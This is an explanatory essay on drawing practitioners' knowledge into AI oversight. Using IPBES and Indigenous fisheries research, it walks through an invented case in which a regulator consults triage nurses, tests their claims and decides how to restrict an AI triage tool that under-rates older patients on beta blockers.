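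IPBES has put much of this into practice through workshops with Indigenous peoples and local communities. It held one for its 2016 assessment of pollinators and three for each of two assessments completed in 2022. Athayde, Cariño and colleagues (2023) surveyed participants for their *Review of the inclusion of Indigenous and local knowledge in IPBES functions*. Community members and scientific authors both thought the workshops particularly effective. But authors often interpreted what they heard through scientific frameworks, some teams had too few people to process what communities sent in, and contributors could not always tell how IPBES had used their input. Only 16 community members and 18 authors replied, and IPBES's own task force ran the survey, though it had little reason to exaggerate IPBES's faults.

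An oversight body may lose the most knowledge late in the process, when it summarises what it has gathered. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *How Indigenous Peoples and local communities can have a greater say* (2026) reports that the diversity of knowledge often disappears when authors reduce rich information to key messages for decision-makers. The regulator could interview nurses well and still give its director a summary with one line about them. The underlying study, *Unpacking the task of synthesis when weaving knowledge systems for biodiversity assessments* (Tengö, Díaz-Reviriego and colleagues, 2026), suggests reporting minority messages alongside majority ones.

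The most practical advice comes from *A Practitioner's Guide for Pairing Indigenous and Western Knowledge Systems*, which Frid, Paul and colleagues (2026) wrote after Canada's federal fisheries department asked for written guidance. The Coastal First Nations, an alliance of Indigenous peoples on Canada's Pacific coast, published the guide. "Pairing" means using the strengths of both knowledge systems without letting either absorb the other.

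A plan to rebuild the herring around the islands of Haida Gwaii takes its targets from a historical baseline grounded in the knowledge of the Haida people, and uses a computer model to compare ways of reaching them. The Ruby Range committee, by contrast, took its target entirely from surveys. The Haida had a signed agreement that committed the federal government to write the plan with them. Even so, the plan took 13 years from the first workshop in 2012 to publication in 2025, which is longer than most AI products last. The Haida also had to win a court injunction against the commercial fishery during that time.

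Frid and colleagues also warn that Indigenous peoples don't always want pairing. They may prefer to use their knowledge for their own decisions, and many object to filling gaps in a process that somebody else designed. The regulator's review is such a process, because the regulator chose the question and wants nurses to fill a gap. Asking nurses to do this is defensible because they work in the same health system and want much the same result. An oversight body would find it much harder to defend asking Māori speakers to help assess a language model. The speakers might prefer to publish their own assessment, or none. The body should accept a refusal and never report it as approval.

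### Eight steps and their costs

| Step | Main cost in the invented case | Sign that it is going wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the decision and who holds it | Less freedom to change the question later | Nobody can name a finding that would change the decision |
| 2. Choose people by peer nomination | A confidential survey of 80 nurses | Everyone chosen is senior and works days |
| 3. Observe the work in place | 120 hours of observers' time | Managers pick the shifts |
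| 4. Record claims with source and scope | About $10,000 to pay 14 nurses | Nurses don't recognise their own accounts |
| 5. Test what can be tested | Six weeks of an analyst's time | The developer chooses the data |
| 6. Keep untestable warnings visible | A longer and less tidy report | Warnings have no review date |
| 7. Decide in two rounds | Three weeks' delay | The final reasons contain an objection that the draft left out |
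| 8. Check later who was right | A year of follow-up | The body publishes only the claims that held up |

The whole review would take about five months. That is too long to leave patients at risk, so the regulator should tell triage staff about the complaint on the first day.

### Stating the decision

The regulator announces that it will either let the hospitals keep using the tool, restrict its use or suspend it. The director will make the decision with advice from the nurses. The regulator also commits to restricting the tool if it under-rates any group of seriously ill patients at least twice as often as comparable patients, so that the regulator can't choose the threshold after seeing the results.

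Being open about who had authority helped one herring project that Frid and colleagues describe. The partners agreed at the design stage, rather than discovering midway, that the government scientists had no power to share decisions. The scientists therefore worked only on the research, while the Kitasoo Xai'xais First Nation and its allies lobbied senior officials for a role in decisions. Participants in eight other joint arrangements recommended drawing a diagram of where each decision is made and by what criteria. Their advice is based on experience, and no one has compared projects with and without the diagram.

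### Choosing whom to ask

Researchers usually gather fishers' knowledge through interviews. *New directions for Indigenous and local knowledge research and application in fisheries* (Jones, Santos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 397 studies, and 56 percent of them used semi-structured interviews, which have planned topics but leave room to follow up an answer. The median study involved 71 people. Of the studies based on interviews, 62 percent gave little or no reason for their sample size, so an official using this research often can't tell why a study included the number of people it did.

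Peer referral is also common. In 46 percent of the interview studies, researchers asked participants to suggest others. One team interviewed only people whom at least 15 of their peers had named. The regulator adapts this by asking all 80 triage nurses to name, in confidence, up to three colleagues whose judgement about very sick patients they trust. It invites the ten with the most nominations. It also invites four people chosen at random from the night and temporary staff whom nobody named, because people tend to nominate those they know.

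Nomination measures reputation, and the review offers no evidence that well-regarded fishers are more accurate. But nomination does find people with relevant experience faster than random sampling does. If 8 of the 80 nurses have noticed a fault, a random sample of 14 has about a one in five chance of including none of them. Fisheries researchers also choose people for their relevant experience. One team interviewed only fishers who hunted with spears at night, because others were unlikely to know the species they were studying.

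Small groups can also estimate totals well. When researchers combined the answers of 33 members of angling clubs in Massachusetts, the resulting estimate of the number of licensed anglers was within 5 percent of the true figure. But averaging works when everybody has some idea of the answer, and it would hide a fault in an AI system that only a few nurses had seen.

### Consent, pay and confidentiality

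IPBES offers a good model for consent. Its *Considerations When Working with Indigenous and Local Knowledge* (2022) says workshop participants learn at the outset what the workshop is for, how the panel will use and store what they share, and who will have access to it. They can correct the draft report and withdraw their information at any time, but they don't have final consent over the assessment's findings, because those are meant to rest on all the available evidence. Nurses should get similar terms, except that once the regulator has confirmed a fault in patients' records, it must still deal with the danger even if it removes a nurse's account.

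Consent also has to be free. BES-Net (2024), a network that supports national ecosystem assessments, explains this as the absence of pressure, intimidation or manipulation. A nurse may find it hard to refuse her manager, so the regulator should invite her directly and not tell the hospital who accepted. In a small department, details of one memorable case can identify both the nurse and the patient. IPBES sometimes replaces confidential details with a general summary, for instance of how people use medicinal plants. The regulator can similarly combine accounts from several hospitals. It can't promise complete secrecy, and should say before the interview that it will act on any immediate danger.

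The regulator pays each of the 14 nurses for 12 hours at $60 an hour, which comes to $10,080, and the hospitals arrange cover. Athayde and colleagues found that lack of funding was a major obstacle for IPBES, because many community members had no employer who would give them time for the work. Frid and colleagues also want projects to budget for participants' time. If the nurses were unpaid, the regulator would hear mostly from those with free evenings or a grievance. The regulator should pay them the same whatever they say, and the money shouldn't come from the developer.

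The oversight body also needs to settle who owns the knowledge. The Canadian guide calls for data-sharing agreements that leave Indigenous peoples in control of their knowledge. Nurses don't have the collective rights of an Indigenous people, but their accounts of where a product fails are valuable to the company that sells it. The agreement should therefore require the developer to get the nurses' consent before using their accounts for anything except fixing the faults they describe.

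### Watching the work

Two observers spend 120 hours in the four departments, including nights and weekends, and notice a practice that no nurse had mentioned. When the tool gives a patient a worryingly low urgency rating, some nurses go back and enter a higher pain score than the patient reported, to raise the rating. The nurses see this as simply the way to get the software to work properly.

This discovery means the regulator has to use the first rating in the computer's log for its review, because the developer's figures from live use count the corrected rating as the tool's own success. Confidentiality also matters because a hospital could discipline a nurse for a false entry.

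The evidence for watching people work comes from research rather than regulation. The studies of US radiologists and Mexican clam fishers took far longer than this review could, and a regulator with 120 hours will miss a lot. Nurses may also follow the rules more closely while somebody is watching, at least for the first few shifts.

### Recording claims without emptying them

Officials need to know where a claim comes from and how far it applies, as the *Makivik* case showed. The regulator therefore records each claim in a standard form. Three of the nurses' claims look like this:

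| Claim | Source | Scope | What the regulator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool under-rates older patients who take beta blockers | 9 of the 12 nurses who treat such patients | Three of the four hospitals | Tested it, and it held up |
| The tool makes more mistakes at night | 5 of 14 nurses | All four hospitals | Tested it, and found no difference |
| New nurses look at the screen before they look at the patient | 3 experienced nurses | Two hospitals | Published it as an open warning |

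Beta blockers are heart drugs that slow the pulse. A racing pulse is a common sign of serious illness, so a patient who takes them can look healthier in their medical records than they are.

A form like this can strip out what made the testimony valuable. Jones and colleagues note that interviews record people's perceptions, opinions and values, which disappear when researchers tabulate the answers in formats familiar to natural scientists. The usual checks on evidence also suit testimony poorly. *Environmental evidence in action* explains that reviewers look for features such as a relevant comparison and replication, and that assessing Indigenous and local knowledge is an entirely different task. A nurse's account of one patient has no comparison group and nobody can repeat it, so an ordinary evidence review would give it almost no weight, even if it was the first sign of a fault.

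Some questions about scope add context instead of removing it. Asking "which shifts, and which patients?" is like asking the Kluane hunters for the routes behind their sheep counts. Asking "how many of you agree?" is riskier, because it can make the one person who noticed something look like an outlier. The form therefore gives 9 of 12 for the first claim, leaving out the other two nurses, who work only with children and could not have seen the problem.

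The entry about beta blockers still leaves out how the nurses knew. One of them noticed that an old man had stopped answering his wife and that his skin was the wrong colour. She thought of the drug only afterwards, as an explanation. If the regulator turned her account into the rule "check for beta blockers", a nurse who followed only the rule could miss a patient whose pulse stayed normal for another reason, such as a pacemaker.

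The regulator can limit this loss but not prevent it. It attaches the nurse's account to the form, asks her to correct the summary, and notes that she relied on the patient's appearance. SwedBio's *Synthesise while acknowledging diverging evidence* suggests producing several kinds of output, such as a video or a workshop as well as a document, so that one perspective doesn't dominate. The director also meets two of the nurses, with their agreement, before deciding. The meeting takes up the director's afternoon, and a persuasive nurse may influence the decision more than she should. But the director can ask the nurses what the form left out.

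### Testing what can be tested

The easiest test uses the developer's own benchmark. The tool agreed with the doctors on 36 of the 60 cases involving older patients on beta blockers (60 percent), and on 1,844 of the other 1,940 cases (95 percent). Because the group makes up only 3 percent of the benchmark, its poor result barely affected the overall score of 94 percent. The nurses told the regulator which group to check. The regulator could have searched for such a group without them, but there are hundreds of possible groups, and some would look bad by chance.

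The benchmark's labels are only doctors' opinions, so the regulator also needs to check the tool against what happened to patients. It finds all the patients over 65 who went into intensive care within 24 hours of arriving. The tool had first rated 18 percent of those who took beta blockers as non-urgent (36 of 200), compared with 6 percent of the others (24 of 400). The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 18 percentage points. The tool has failed the test the regulator set in advance.

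In the year before the hospitals bought the tool, the nurses had also under-rated 16 of 160 such patients on beta blockers, or 10 percent. The tool probably made under-rating more common, but this difference is much less certain, with an interval of about 1 to 15 percentage points.

The claim about nights fails because the tool under-rated the same share of seriously ill patients, 7 percent, by day and by night. Nurses may notice its mistakes more at night because fewer doctors are around to catch them. That would be worth telling the hospitals, although it isn't a fault in the software.

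Testing has worked well where the facts can still be checked, as with the bowhead whales under the ice. The official data need the same scrutiny as the testimony. Jones and colleagues point out that underwater fish counts, which scientists often treat as independent evidence, have their own serious sampling biases. If the regulator had used the developer's corrected ratings, it might have concluded that the nurses were wrong.

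### Warnings that nobody can test yet

For example, three experienced nurses might believe that new colleagues are losing the habit of looking at the patient first. No hospital keeps records of where a nurse looks, and any harm might take years to show. The regulator could publish the nurses' warning beside the AI tool's accuracy score and list the warning's source, the evidence that would settle it, and a review date. The developer could add a reply.

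Publishing every worry would soon produce a list that nobody reads. The regulator should therefore combine duplicates and remove warnings that later evidence contradicts, but never remove one just because it is old. It can also consider whether a minor precaution is worthwhile in the meantime. Here, hospitals could have new nurses work without the tool for their first month. That would be a small burden and easy to stop, so it doesn't need the kind of proof a ban would.

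### When practitioners disagree

Frid and colleagues advise finding out whether people disagree about how a system works or about what they value. The nurses disagree about both. Disagreement about how the system works may call for more research, while disagreement about values calls for a different conversation.

Three of the 12 nurses say the tool handles patients on beta blockers well. All three work at the fourth hospital, where the computer automatically sends each patient's medication list to the tool. So both groups are right about their own departments, and their disagreement points to a possible fix that a nine-to-three vote would not have revealed.

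They also disagree about the remedy. Moving every older patient on beta blockers out of the non-urgent category would affect about 6,000 people a year, or roughly four a day in each department. Eight nurses support this. The other six object that people with painful but less dangerous injuries would wait even longer. More data could show how much longer, but not how to weigh that wait against a missed emergency. Patients have at least as much right as nurses to be heard on this.

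Tengö and colleagues warn in a 2014 paper that disputes over policy can look like disputes over evidence, and that pressure for consensus can make it seem, falsely, that everyone shares the experts' view. *Contesting and integrating multiple ways of knowing in collaborative natural resource governance*, a study of public rangelands in Wyoming, found that participants interpreted knowledge strategically, in line with their roles and values. Some nurses may object only because they dislike the software. The regulator doesn't need to work out everyone's motives, but it should report both positions on waiting times, with the reasons for each, and have the director state which one prevailed and why.

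### Deciding twice

The director's draft decision lets the hospitals keep the tool, provided the other three also send it their medication lists. In the draft, the director explains why the regulator rejected the claim about nights. The nurses and the developer get three weeks to reply, and the regulator publishes their replies so that neither can lobby in private.

The nurses reply that the list is often blank when a patient arrives by ambulance. The regulator checks and finds it blank in 30 percent of cases. In its final decision, the regulator therefore bars the tool from rating anyone over 65 as non-urgent until somebody has entered the patient's medicines or a nurse has assessed the patient without the tool. The first version would have seemed to fix the problem completely but left nearly a third of these patients unprotected.

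A second round helps only if the draft contains the real objections, as the court required of the minister in *Makivik*. IPBES holds workshops while its assessments are still in draft, so that communities can challenge how authors have represented them. In the Canadian interviews that Frid and colleagues cite, a government official advised colleagues, "You can't just say no". Officials should explain the obstacle so that others can look for a way around it. Nurses would still have no veto, and a director who has already made up her mind can ignore the second round as easily as the first.

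### Checking who was right

Before the new rules take effect, the regulator records what each side expects. The developer predicts that medication lists will solve the problem, while most of the nurses think their own assessments will matter more. If all the hospitals made both changes on the same day, a fall in missed cases from 18 to 7 percent would not show which change had worked. So the regulator has the three hospitals start sending medication lists at different times, while nurses at all three assess the affected patients from the beginning.

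One review can't show how reliable nurses are in general, but over many reviews the regulator could publish how often practitioners' claims held up and how often developers' did. Fisheries research has few such figures. The regulator's figures could include only claims that somebody was able to test, and they would undercount good warnings. If hospitals respond to a warning by training new nurses without the tool, and those nurses turn out to be observant, the three who raised the alarm may seem to have worried about nothing.
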